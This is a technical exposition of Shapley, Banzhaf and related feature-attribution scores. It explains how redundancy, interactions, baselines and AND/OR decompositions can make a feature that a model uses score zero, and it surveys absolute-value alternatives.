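In an OR, the redundancy comes from the model, but it can also come from the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In their dataset, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the two ways of averaging over missing features give these games.

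| Features on | Value with background data | Value when conditioning on known features |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With background data, x₁ scores 1/2 and x₂ scores 0. With conditioning, x₂ gives the same information as x₁, so each scores 1/4. The dividends are then +1/2 for each feature alone and −1/2 for the pair. These are half the dividends of the OR game, even though the model has no interactions and uses only one feature.

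Janzing and colleagues regard the second result as a mistake, because it gives credit to a feature that the model ignores. Sarpong and Commey see a use for both methods. Background data shows what happens when a feature's value is forced to change, while conditioning shows what someone can infer about the prediction from learning that value. They ask authors to state which one they computed.

With conditioning, scores depend on how many copies of a feature are on the list. In their 2020 critique of Shapley explanations, Kumar and colleagues add a feature C that copies feature B, next to a third feature A. B's score becomes 1/3 of its effect alone plus 1/6 of its effect when A is known, whereas both weights were 1/2 before. Suppose the value is 1 when A and B are both known, and 0 otherwise. Without the copy, A and B score 1/2 each. If C can stand in for B, then B and C score 1/6 each and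 A rises to 2/3, although the model's behaviour on real data has not changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that if B is a sensitive attribute and C a seemingly harmless proxy, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different scores.

The weights 1/3 and 1/6 also appear in *What makes you unique?* (2021), which uses a game based on entropy. In that game too, a duplicate shrinks a variable's score, but not to zero.

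One remedy is to score the copies as a group. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, group any features that interact through the model or the data. In their example, a model outputs X₁ + X₃, and X₂ equals X₃. They say that X₂ and X₃ would each score more than X₁ under conditioning, but this appears to be a mistake. If X₁ is independent of the other two, X₂ and X₃ split a single effect, so each gets half of what X₁ gets. As a group, they score the same as X₁.

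### Why a negative term can mean two things

Under conditioning, one dividend can contain both a correction for shared information and a real interaction in the model. Knowing x₁ reveals something about x₂, so the value of {x₁} already includes part of x₂'s effect, and vice versa. The pair's dividend subtracts the part counted twice.

Suppose the model is the sum x₁ + x₂, and x₂ is again a copy of x₁. At (1, 1), the average output is 1 with nothing known and 2 with either feature known. The dividends are +1, +1 and −1, the same as for an OR with a baseline of zeros, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the redundancy is in the model or in the data.

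The dividend's sign isn't reliable either. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the pair's dividend is −1/2 at the input (1, 1) but +1/2 at (0, 0), where each feature lowers the prediction and the dividend offsets part of that drop. Enouen and Liu therefore use the covariance between the dividend and the model's output across all inputs. They call an interaction redundant if the covariance is negative, meaning that the two tend to move in opposite directions, and synergistic if it is positive. This correctly classifies the copied feature as redundant. But they acknowledge that the covariance also mixes redundancy and synergy when a set of features has both, and they prove that Shapley scores cannot separate the two.

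Their real-data example of redundancy is a model that predicts which type of tree covers a plot of land. The most important features, altitude and soil type, overlap because alpine soils occur only high up and some montane soils only lower down. A model that added up one curve per feature reached 72.4% accuracy, while one that also allowed a few interactions reached 82.2%.

König and colleagues show that the effects of correlation and interaction can cancel completely. In one of their datasets, the outcome is the sum of two independent features. In the other, the features have a correlation of 0.5 and the outcome also includes √6 times their product. In both datasets, each feature alone explains half of the variance and together they explain all of it. The pair's dividend is therefore 0 in both, so one cannot detect the second dataset's interaction even from the complete game. König and colleagues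 separate the two effects by fitting an additional model without interactions, which requires going back to the data.

Dependence between features can even make a feature's contributions cancel in a model with no interaction terms. König and colleagues describe students who earn 4 exam points for doing their homework and 2 for attending a review session. Half of the students do their homework. Of those, a quarter attend the session, compared with three-quarters of the other students. If the session were worth 0.8 points instead of 2, learning only that a student who did both had attended would lower her expected score from 2.4 to 1.8, because attendance suggests that she skipped her homework. If her homework were already known, learning that she attended would raise her expected score from 4.2 to 4.8. These contributions of −0.6 and +0.6 average to zero, so attendance has a Shapley and Banzhaf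 value of zero, although attending always adds 0.8 points in this model.

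## Why every weighted sum of dividends can miss a feature

Features in an exclusive-or model score zero under both Shapley and Banzhaf. A counting argument shows that for any choice of weights, some model has a feature that affects the output but scores zero.

### Too many dividends for one number

The argument has three premises:

1. Each feature gets a single number as its score.
2. That number is a weighted sum of the dividends of the sets containing the feature, with weights fixed in advance.
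3. Those dividends can take any values at all.

The third premise holds because any weighted sum of ANDs can be a model, and the weights are its dividends. An AND of binary features is their product. So with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, the model x₁ − 3x₁x₂x₃ has a dividend of 1 for {1}, −3 for {1, 2, 3} and 0 for every other set.

With n ≥ 2 features, a given feature i belongs to 2^(n−1) sets, so it has at least two dividends. Let A and B be two different sets that contain i, with weights w_A and w_B. If one of the weights is zero, i scores zero in a game where only the set with zero weight has a non-zero dividend. If neither weight is zero, let d(A) = w_B and d(B) = −w_A, with all other dividends zero. The score is then w_A·w_B − w_B·w_A = 0. In both cases, i has a non-zero dividend, so it is not null.

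For the Shapley value with two features, the weights are 1 for {1} and 1/2 for {1, 2}. The recipe gives dividends of 1/2 and −1, which are half of feature 1's dividends in exclusive-or.

A score of zero is one linear equation in 2^(n−1) unknowns, the dividends of the sets that contain the feature. With ten features, there are 512 unknowns, and the solutions form a 511-dimensional space. Multiplying any solution by 1,000 gives another solution, so a score of zero does not limit the size of the feature's effects unless the output itself is bounded.

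The argument does not establish how often this happens. If the dividends were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that their weighted sum is exactly zero would be zero. Exact zeros come from regularities such as the symmetry of parity, but a sum near zero only requires the positive and negative terms to roughly balance.

### Games in which every feature scores zero

The same counting works for all n scores together. A game with v(∅) = 0 has 2^n − 1 other values, which can be chosen freely. The n Shapley values are linear in these and can equal any n numbers, so setting them all to zero removes exactly n dimensions. The games in which every feature scores zero therefore form a space of dimension 2^n − 1 − n, which is 1 for two features, 4 for three, and 1,013 (out of 1,023) for ten.

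Kleinberg and Weiss analysed this "null space" in *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* (1985). Two games have the same Shapley values exactly when their difference lies in the null space, so the problem arises for any scores, not only scores of zero. For a ten-feature model, the games that share its scores form a 1,013-dimensional family.

*Veto players, the kernel of the Shapley value and its characterization* (Béal, Rémila and Solal, 2014) gives building blocks for the whole null space, one for each set of two or more features. Apart from a constant factor, each block has value 1 when all but one of the set's features are on, and 0 otherwise. For a pair, this is exclusive-or. For three features, it is a model that outputs 1 when exactly two are on. Adding a feature to the empty coalition then leaves the output unchanged, adding it to either of the other features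 alone raises the output by 1, and adding it to both lowers the output by 1. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3 = 0.

The three-feature counterexample from Naudot and colleagues has value 1 only for {1} and {2, 3}. It equals half the exclusive-or of features 1 and 2, plus half that of 1 and 3, minus half that of 2 and 3.

### New weights, new zeros

The Banzhaf value in the "exactly two of three" model is (0 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1/4, so Banzhaf weights avoid this zero, but they produce zeros in other models. The models below have the form x₁ − c·x₁x₂x₃, again with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. Feature 1 adds 1 to every coalition except {2, 3}, to which it adds 1 − c.

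| c | Feature 1's contribution to {2, 3} | Shapley value, 1 − c/3 | Banzhaf value, 1 − c/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3.5 | −2.5 | −1/6 | 1/8 |
| 4 | −3 | −1/3 | 0 |

At c = 3 only the Shapley value is zero, and at c = 4 only the Banzhaf value is zero. Between these two points, one score indicates that feature 1 raises the output and the other indicates that it lowers it. Both scores are calculated correctly, but Shapley gives the contribution to {2, 3} a weight of 1/3 and Banzhaf gives it 1/4, which is enough of a difference to change the sign.

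Other semivalues can miss feature 1 in the same way. If a semivalue gives the three-way dividend a weight of p, feature 1 scores 1 − cp, which is zero at c = 1/p. Setting p to zero prevents this cancellation, but then the score leaves out three-way dividends, and every feature in a three-way AND scores zero.

Kwon and Zou's *WeightedSHAP* (2022) drops the efficiency axiom and allows different weights for different coalition sizes, but the counting argument still applies to any fixed choice of weights. Choosing the weights after looking at the game can reveal a hidden feature, as switching from Shapley to Banzhaf does for feature 1 at c = 3, but some features score zero under every semivalue.

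### A switch that scores zero under every semivalue

Consider a model that follows the rule "if x₁ is 1, output x₂; otherwise, output x₃". As a polynomial, this is

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1x_2+(1-x_1)x_3=x_3+x_1x_2-x_1x_3.$$

With a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and an input of (1, 1, 1), the game is as follows.

| Coalition S | Feature the model reads | v(S) | d(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | x₃ | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | x₂ | 0 | 0 |
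| {2} | x₃ | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | x₂ | 0 | −1 |
| {2, 3} | x₃ | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | x₂ | 1 | 0 |

Switching on x₁ changes the output from x₃ to x₂. This raises the output by 1 when only x₂ is on and lowers it by 1 when only x₃ is on. In the other two cases x₂ and x₃ are equal, so the output doesn't change. The +1 and −1 contributions are to coalitions of the same size, which a semivalue must weight equally, so they cancel and x₁ scores zero under every semivalue.

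Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, proves the general rule behind this example. Take the dividend of a set of t features that includes i. As with Shapley and Banzhaf, it counts only in coalitions that contain the other t − 1 members, and a binomial coefficient gives the number of these with m features. If p_m is the semivalue's weight for each coalition of size m, the dividend's total weight is

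$$\sum_{m=t-1}^{n-1}\binom{n-t}{m-t+1}\,p_m.$$

The weight on each dividend depends on the set's size t but not on which features are in the set. A semivalue is therefore a weighted sum of the feature's n order totals, and a feature scores zero under all semivalues exactly when all its order totals are zero. With three features, x₁ meets this condition when d({1}) = 0, d({1, 2, 3}) = 0 and d({1, 2}) = −d({1, 3}). The dividends of x₁ in the switch model are therefore the only nonzero pattern that does so, up to a constant factor. With ten features, each feature has 512 dividends but only ten order totals, so the patterns that score zero under all semivalues form a 502-dimensional space.

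Under Shapley and Banzhaf, x₂ and x₃ each score 1/2. A model that computes (x₂ + x₃)/2 and ignores x₁ would get the same three scores.

x₁'s zero score does not depend on using a baseline of zeros. Suppose the background data make each feature 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The average output is then 1/2. At the input (1, 1, 1), x₂ and x₃ have dividends of 1/4 each, the pair {1, 2} has +1/4, and the pair {1, 3} has −1/4. x₁ still scores zero under every semivalue. But x₂ now has a Shapley value of 3/8 and x₃ only 1/8, so the scores at least favour the feature that the model uses at this input.

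At (1, 1, 1), x₁ has a score of zero even though it decides which of the other two features matters. If x₂ changes to 0, the output falls to 0 when x₁ is 1 and stays at 1 when x₁ is 0. Some readers may still find the zero acceptable, because x₂ and x₃ agree at this input, so changing x₁ alone leaves the output at 1. With the uniform background, x₁ has a Shapley value of zero at the four inputs where x₂ equals x₃, and 1/4 or −1/4 at the other four.

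The other features' scores can help reveal the dividends that cancel in x₁'s score. In the zero-baseline game, the order totals for pairs are 0 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −1 for x₃. These totals give three equations in the three unknown pair dividends, and the only solution is +1 for {1, 2}, −1 for {1, 3} and 0 for {2, 3}. A reader who had enough different semivalues for all three features could therefore reconstruct the whole game.

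With four features, this is no longer always possible. Fried gives an example equivalent to

$$(x_1-x_4)(x_2-x_3)=x_1x_2-x_1x_3-x_2x_4+x_3x_4.$$

Each feature belongs to one pair with a dividend of +1 and one with −1, so all four score zero under every semivalue. With n features, the games in which every feature scores zero under every semivalue form a space of 2^n − n² + n − 2 dimensions, which is 2 for four features and 932 for ten.

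Fried measured how much of a game these scores can recover in practice by treating each game's values as a vector and computing the share of its squared length that lies outside those dimensions. For ten players, the share was 0.996 in games about splitting the cost of an airport and 0.90 in weighted voting, but only 0.089 in random games. Fried expects feature attribution to be closer to the random games, though none of the measured games came from a machine-learning model. Even a high share doesn't rule out a false zero. Any game that depends only on how many features are on has a share of 1, including ten-bit parity, where every feature has a Shapley and Banzhaf value of zero.

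### Is the efficiency axiom to blame?

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that the efficiency axiom makes some features' scores too low because it fixes the total of all the scores. If efficiency were the only cause, dropping it should remove the false zeros.

Dropping the efficiency axiom does not prevent these zeros. The Banzhaf value lacks efficiency, and it is still zero for exclusive-or, parity, x₁ − 4x₁x₂x₃ and the switch. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) showed in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* that dropping efficiency from the Shapley axioms leaves the semivalues, of which Shapley is the only efficient one. Every semivalue gives the switch a zero, so choosing a different one does not help.

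Conversely, a score can be efficient and still detect the switch, as long as it isn't linear. One such rule divides v(N) in proportion to each feature's average absolute contribution, using Shapley's weights. In the zero-baseline game, these averages are 1/3 for x₁ and 1/2 for each of the others. Scaling them to add up to v(N) = 1 gives scores of 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8.

Efficiency does cause a problem in exclusive-or, however. Together with symmetry, it forces both features' scores to zero, even under a nonlinear rule such as the proportional rule. A symmetric rule that never gives a non-null feature a score of zero must therefore be neither linear nor efficient. Chang and colleagues are right that efficiency is an obstacle, but removing it without also removing linearity is not enough.

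Il Idrissi and colleagues consider efficiency the most important axiom for explaining models, because it ties the scores to the quantity being explained. Dubey and colleagues think it is natural for dividing a payoff fairly, but not for measuring the prospects of playing a given role in a game. A feature score can serve either purpose, by breaking a prediction into parts that add up or by measuring how much the model depends on a feature. A false zero is a problem mainly for the second use.

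Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest keeping efficiency but splitting the dividends unequally. Their "Harsanyi set" contains every rule that divides each dividend among its members in fixed, non-negative shares that add up to 1. One such rule gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ weights of 1, 1 and 2, and splits each dividend in proportion to its members' weights. In the switch model, x₁ then gets 1/2 of the +1 and 1/3 of the −1, for a score of 1/6. But the rule is still linear, so x₁'s shares can still cancel in a model with different coefficients. In x₃ + 2x₁x₂ − 3x₁x₃, for example, x₁ scores 2/2 − 3/3 = 0.

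Rules with proportional shares like these are weighted Shapley values. Fried proves that all of them together determine the whole game, even though each one is efficient. By contrast, the semivalues together leave part of the game undetermined, and nearly all of them lack efficiency. Fried attributes this gap to the semivalues' equal treatment of features, which weighted Shapley values give up. For a single score, linearity alone guarantees a false zero, whether or not the score treats features equally.

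### Three ways out

To avoid false zeros, a method must violate at least one of the argument's premises. It can be nonlinear, report more than one number per feature, or apply only to some games or inputs.

*Absolute Shapley Value* (Liu, 2020) gives up linearity by taking the absolute value of each marginal contribution before averaging. (The players in that paper are training examples, not features.) With positive weights, this average is zero only if every contribution is zero. Taking the absolute value after averaging would not help, because a Shapley score of zero would stay zero.

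A continuous score without false zeros cannot be positive for features that raise the output and negative for features that lower it. To see why, suppose the model x₁ is changed gradually into −x₁ by adding an x₁x₂ term, lowering the coefficient of x₁ from 1 to −1, and then removing the extra term. A continuous score for feature 1 that starts positive and ends negative must be zero at some point. That zero is false because feature 1 has a non-zero dividend at every stage and so is never null.

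Adding a few more weighted sums does not fully solve the problem, because with n features, any list of fewer than 2^(n−1) sums will all equal zero for some non-null pattern of dividends. With ten features, a guarantee would take 512 numbers per feature. Scoring groups of features is more efficient. Fried shows that interaction scores for sets of up to half the features, calculated separately for each coalition size, determine the entire game.

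A single nonlinear number, reported alongside the Shapley score, can warn that a zero score is hiding a feature's effect. The Shapley residual from Kumar and colleagues is a vector that is zero exactly when the feature makes the same contribution to every coalition. If the Shapley score is also zero, that contribution must be zero, so the feature is null. In the switch model, the contributions of x₁ are 0, +1, −1 and 0, so its residual is not zero. The length of the residual is enough for this warning, but it does not show which other features are involved.

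If games are restricted to monotone ones, only null features have a Shapley or Banzhaf value of zero. Scoring accuracy instead of the model's output is one way to get a monotone game. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defines the value of a set of features as minus the average squared error when estimating the model's output from those features alone. An extra feature can never make the best estimate worse, so no feature's score is negative, and a score of zero means the feature never changes the estimate.

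For the switch model with uniform background data, the Shapley values divide the output's variance, 1/4, among the three features. The value is 1/16 for x₁ and 3/32 each for x₂ and x₃. These scores describe the model's behaviour across all inputs, so they cannot explain one particular prediction.

Even in a monotone game, the scores do not reveal which features work together. Fried starts with a game whose value is the square of the number of features that are on. With four features, each has a Shapley value of 4. Adding (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) keeps the game monotone and leaves every semivalue unchanged. But it raises the value of features 1 and 2 together from 4 to 5, and lowers the value of features 1 and 3 together from 4 to 3.

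## How the baseline and the choice of terms create or remove cancellation

Both features of an exclusive-or model score zero at the input (1, 1) when the baseline is (0, 0). These scores come from dividends of +1, +1 and −2, which depend on both the model and the baseline. Changing the baseline changes the dividends and often the scores.

### Exclusive-or with background data

Suppose that background data replace the single baseline, and that each background feature is 1 with probability p, independently of the other. With both features off, the average output is the probability that the two differ, 2p(1 − p). With only feature 1 on, the output is 1 when feature 2 is 0, which has probability 1 − p. The same goes for feature 2 alone. With both on, the output is 0. So

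$$d(\{1\})=(1-p)-2p(1-p)=(1-p)(1-2p),$$

$$d(\{1,2\})=0-2(1-p)+2p(1-p)=-2(1-p)^2.$$

Each feature's Shapley and Banzhaf value is therefore

$$(1-p)(1-2p)-(1-p)^2=-p(1-p).$$

| p | Own dividend (contribution with the other feature off) | Half of the pair's dividend | Contribution with the other feature on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +0.72 | −0.81 | −0.90 | −0.09 |
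| 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

At p = 0 the cancellation is exact. At p = 0.1, the terms +0.72 and −0.81 sum to −0.09, so most of the effect still cancels. At p = 0.5 the feature's own dividend is zero, so nothing cancels. At p = 0.9 the score is again −0.09, but the feature now lowers the output whether the other feature is on or off, so a reader cannot distinguish this case from p = 0.1 by the score alone.

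Functional ANOVA, a similar decomposition from statistics, splits a model into main effects and interactions. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) show in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that its terms, evaluated at the input, equal the dividends if both use the same reference. They also prove that averaging over background data gives the same game as using the mean as a single baseline if the features are independent and the model is linear in each feature separately, as the exclusive-or polynomial is. Averaging with p = 0.1 is therefore equivalent to using the baseline (0.1, 0.1).

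### Cancellation between reference inputs

The score −p(1 − p) also has a simpler derivation. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that a Shapley value computed with background data is the average of the Shapley values computed with each background input as the baseline. For feature 1 of the exclusive-or model, the baselines (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) all give zero. The baseline (0, 1) differs from the input only in feature 1, and changing that feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so feature 1 scores −1. This baseline has probability p(1 − p), so the average is −p(1 − p).

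Averaging over references can also create cancellation. Suppose a model outputs a person's income, and we explain its output for someone whose income is exactly average. Income raises the output relative to poorer people and lowers it relative to richer people, and these differences average to zero. This averaging happens inside v, before anyone computes a dividend, so income is null in the averaged game. Even with a complete list of dividends, a reader could not tell that the model uses income.

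Merrick and Taly found something close to this in a model of hourly bike rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day scored only 3, against 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest absolute score of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual reference inputs. The hour's scores also varied widely across references, which made their average hard to estimate. A sample of 100 references gave the hour a score of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15.

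In Merrick and Taly's model of who earns more than $50,000 a year, education scored −0.01 for a well-educated person with a surprisingly low prediction. They then clustered the references by the scores each one produced. Education averaged −0.47 in a cluster with 2% of the references, −0.15 in one with 10%, and +0.08 in one with 28%.

A reference can also make a score small without cancellation. In an invented example, a moving company hires applicants who are both male and good lifters. In the background data, 90% of applicants are male and half are good lifters, all of them male. For a male applicant who lifts well, being male scores 0.05 and lifting scores 0.45, although the rule treats the two features alike. Most references are already male, so setting that feature to male seldom changes the hiring decision. With a baseline of zeros, each feature would score 0.5.

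### Was the zero an error?

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, would say that it was. A baseline is supposed to make a feature absent, and they argue that a badly chosen one leaves part of the feature's effect in place, which then turns up as extra dividends. Their example is the model

$$f(x_p,x_q)=w(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$$

at the input (3, 4). With the baseline (2, 3), setting either feature to its baseline value makes the product zero. The only dividend is then w for the pair, and each feature scores w/2. With the baseline (1, 1), the two single features have dividends of −4w and −3w, and the pair has 6w. The scores become −w for the first feature and 0 for the second, because −3w + 3w = 0. In general, k wrong baseline values can turn a single product into as many as 2^k terms.

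The same reasoning applies to exclusive-or, which can be rewritten as

$$x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2=\tfrac12-2\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big)\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big).$$

By this standard, the right baseline is (1/2, 1/2). It leaves one dividend, −1/2 for the pair, so each feature scores −1/4, as in the p = 0.5 row above. The zero score therefore came from using (0, 0) as the baseline.

Ren and colleagues learn baselines that remove as much of the original effects as possible while creating few new ones. They measure this with a ratio of leftover and new effects, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the ratio was 0.66 for a baseline of zeros, 0.80 for the average pixel value and 0.12 for the learned baseline. Because the method is designed to produce low values of this kind, the result mainly shows that such baselines exist. Having few terms also can't be the only criterion for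 a baseline when explaining a single input, because a baseline equal to that input leaves no dividends.

The opposing view is that each baseline corresponds to a different question. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the AND model at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores 1/2. With (1, 0), the first scores 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. They consider both answers valid. Merrick and Taly likewise want the person who asks for the explanation to choose the references. If a student asks why an essay got a B+, the useful comparison is with essays that got an A−, rather than with all essays.

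Changing the baseline changed three feature scores for a rejected loan application with a predicted default risk of 0.28. The applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00 when the baseline was all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it was accepted applications only. The average risk among accepted applications was 0.05, so the three features together account for roughly 0.07 of the 0.23 gap between that average and the applicant's risk.

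Treating a baseline as a question makes sense when someone wants that specific comparison, as the loan applicant might. It is less convincing for an image model with an all-black baseline, because few people want to know how a photograph differs from a black image. The black image is meant to represent missing content, and Ren and colleagues argue that it can do so poorly. For exclusive-or, the scores of zero against the baseline (0, 0) correctly divide a difference of 0 between two interchangeable features. It would be wrong to conclude from those scores that the model ignores the features.

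### Inputs that never occur

Both views assume that the model's outputs on hybrid inputs are useful, even though a hybrid can combine values that never occur together. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) gives the examples of a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic one and a birth date after graduation.

An entire explanation can come from such inputs. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) describes three binary features for which the combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible, and a model that outputs 1 for that combination and 0 for everything else. The model therefore always outputs 0 on real data. But with the input (0, 0, 0) and the baseline (1, 1, 1), changing only the third feature from its baseline value to its input value produces (1, 1, 0), and the Shapley values are −1/6, −1/6 and 1/3.

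Cancellation can also come from impossible inputs. Suppose the two features of the exclusive-or model always agree in the background data. With both off, the average output is now 0. Switching on feature 1 raises it by 1 − p when feature 2 is off and lowers it by 1 − p when feature 2 is on, so the score is zero for every p. Both contributions come entirely from hybrids in which the features disagree, which never happens in the data. If v instead conditions on the known features, every coalition has value 0, so both features are null and their scores are zero without any cancellation.

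Kumar and colleagues object that a model's predictions in such regions are extrapolations, which may have nothing to do with the prediction being explained. They also cite researchers who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs an explanation method uses, so the explanations make the models look fair.

However, an impossible input can be a fair test of what a function computes. Two light switches wired as an exclusive-or are still wired that way if people always flip them together. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) distinguishes two aims. Background data suit explanations that are true to the model, and conditioning suits explanations that are true to the data. There is some evidence that people find the first kind easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a version that draws each missing feature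 separately as the clearest, even though it produces more impossible combinations than ordinary background data do.

### ANDs, ORs and mixtures of the two

Fixing v determines the dividends, but a sum of ANDs weighted by dividends is only one way to write v. In this form, an OR of three features needs seven AND terms, each with a weight of +1 or −1.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, add OR terms, which count when S contains at least one feature in the term's set. They have a review in mind that contains the words "boring" and "disappointing", either of which is enough to make it negative. If v is to be a sum of OR terms alone, apart from the constant v(∅), the term for a non-empty set S must be

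$$d_{\text{or}}(S)=-\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(N\setminus L).$$

In the three-way OR, v(N∖L) is 1 unless L contains all three features. For one or two features, the alternating signs add up to zero, so there is no OR term. For all three, the one value that is 0 leaves a term of +1. The three-way OR therefore has one OR term instead of seven AND terms. Swapping "on" and "off" turns an OR into an AND, so the three-way AND has one AND term or seven OR terms.

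Li and Zhang work in Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which explains neural networks with a mixture of both kinds of term. As Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, the method splits every output into two parts:

$$v_{\text{and}}(S)=\tfrac12v(S)+\gamma_S,\qquad v_{\text{or}}(S)=\tfrac12v(S)-\gamma_S.$$

AND terms describe the first part of v(S), and OR terms describe the second. For each coalition S, the adjustable number γ_S moves value from one part to the other. The two parts add up to v(S), so every choice of the γ's reproduces all 2^n outputs exactly. The method searches for the γ's that give the smallest sum of the terms' absolute values, which tends to make most terms zero. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) still uses this search.

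For the three-way OR, setting every γ to zero gives seven AND terms of size 1/2 and one OR term of 1/2, a total of 4. Moving everything into the AND part raises the total to 7, while moving everything into the OR part lowers it to 1, so the search finds the single OR term.

### Why the sparsest split is not unique

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, give a function of five features that is a sum of three AND terms and one OR term, or equally of six AND terms. The search prefers the description with four terms. In other cases, it has no preference. The sum of two binary features is an example, because

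$$x_1+x_2=(x_1\text{ OR }x_2)+(x_1\text{ AND }x_2).$$

Each side has two terms of size 1, for a total of 2. Neither term on the left is an interaction, but both terms on the right are. The search can return either side or any mixture of the two.

Chen and colleagues ran the search twice, from different starting values of γ, on one sentence and one BERT sentiment classifier. The 100 strongest terms from the two runs overlapped by only 21%. They describe the results as two local minima with similar totals, but each term is a linear function of the γ's plus a constant, so the total is convex and every local minimum is also a global one. Either the two runs reached different solutions with the same minimum total, as can happen for x₁ + x₂, or at least one run stopped before reaching the minimum.

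Their remedy is to analyse several networks trained for the same task together and favour terms that all of them share. This increased the overlap between networks, including between two image classifiers with different architectures. Some of the increase comes from the method itself, which also encourages the networks to use similar γ's. Agreement between networks is a sensible way to choose among equally accurate descriptions, but it doesn't show that the rejected ones are wrong.

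### Terms can change while marginal contributions stay fixed

Exclusive-or at (1, 1), again with the baseline (0, 0), can be described in at least four ways. The last uses exclusive-or itself as a basic term, much as the Fourier transform represents parity with one function besides the constant.

| Description | Terms | Positive part of feature 1's score | Negative part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
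| AND terms only | +1 for each feature, −2 for the pair | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| OR terms only | −1 for each feature, +2 for the pair | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sparsest mixture | +1 for the OR, −1 for the AND | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| One exclusive-or term | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1's own term is +1 in the first description, −1 in the second, and absent from the other two descriptions, but its score is the same in all four. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) explains that, for mixtures of AND and OR terms, this happens because the Shapley value divides each term equally among its features. More generally, any linear score must give the same result for every set of terms that adds up to v.

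The amount of cancellation among the terms falls from 1 to 1/2 to 0, although the model and the baseline stay the same. Any statistic that adds up positive and negative terms separately has this problem, including the strengths that Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plot for neural networks in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*.

Marginal contributions do not have this problem, because they are differences between values of v. Feature 1's marginal contributions are +1 and −1 in all four descriptions. In an OR of ten features, replacing the AND terms with a single OR term removes the large positive and negative totals behind each score, but it does not change the marginal contributions, so the dilution remains.

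## Reporting magnitudes instead of signed sums

Features in an exclusive-or model score zero because their contributions of +1 and −1 average to zero. The average of the absolute values is 1. An analyst can take absolute values of either the dividends or the marginal contributions, and the resulting scores can differ greatly.

### Absolute dividends and absolute contributions

The absolute dividend sum splits each dividend equally, as the Shapley value does, but ignores its sign:

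$$D_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{|d(S)|}{|S|}.$$

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) suggests a version of this, averaged over many inputs, because main effects and interactions can otherwise cancel. Its example is the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. Suppose the two features are independent with mean zero, and the input is (1, −1). With background data, feature 1 has a dividend of +1 alone and −2 with feature 2, as in exclusive-or. Its Shapley value is 1 − 1 = 0, but its absolute dividend sum is 1 + 1 = 2.

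The mean absolute contribution averages the sizes of the marginal contributions instead:

$$M_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p(S)\,\big|v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big|.$$

With Shapley weights for p(S), this is the measure Liu proposed for training examples. One can also average the positive and negative contributions separately, or report only the largest change. The table gives all of these measures for the small models, with a baseline of zeros, an input of ones and Shapley weights.

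| Feature | Shapley value | Absolute dividend sum | Mean absolute contribution | Positive total | Negative total | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature of AND | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Either feature of OR | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Either feature of exclusive-or | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| Any feature of three-bit parity | 1/3 | 13/3 | 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
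| x₁ in the switch model | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 1 |

In the switch model, x₁'s contributions of +1 and −1 each have a Shapley weight of 1/6, so the positive total is 1/6, the negative total is −1/6, and the mean absolute contribution is 1/3.

The positive and negative totals add up to the Shapley value, and their difference is the mean absolute contribution, so a reader can calculate both totals from these two values. For three-bit parity, the Shapley value is 1/3 and the mean absolute contribution is 1, so the positive total is (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3 and the negative total is −(1 − 1/3)/2 = −1/3.

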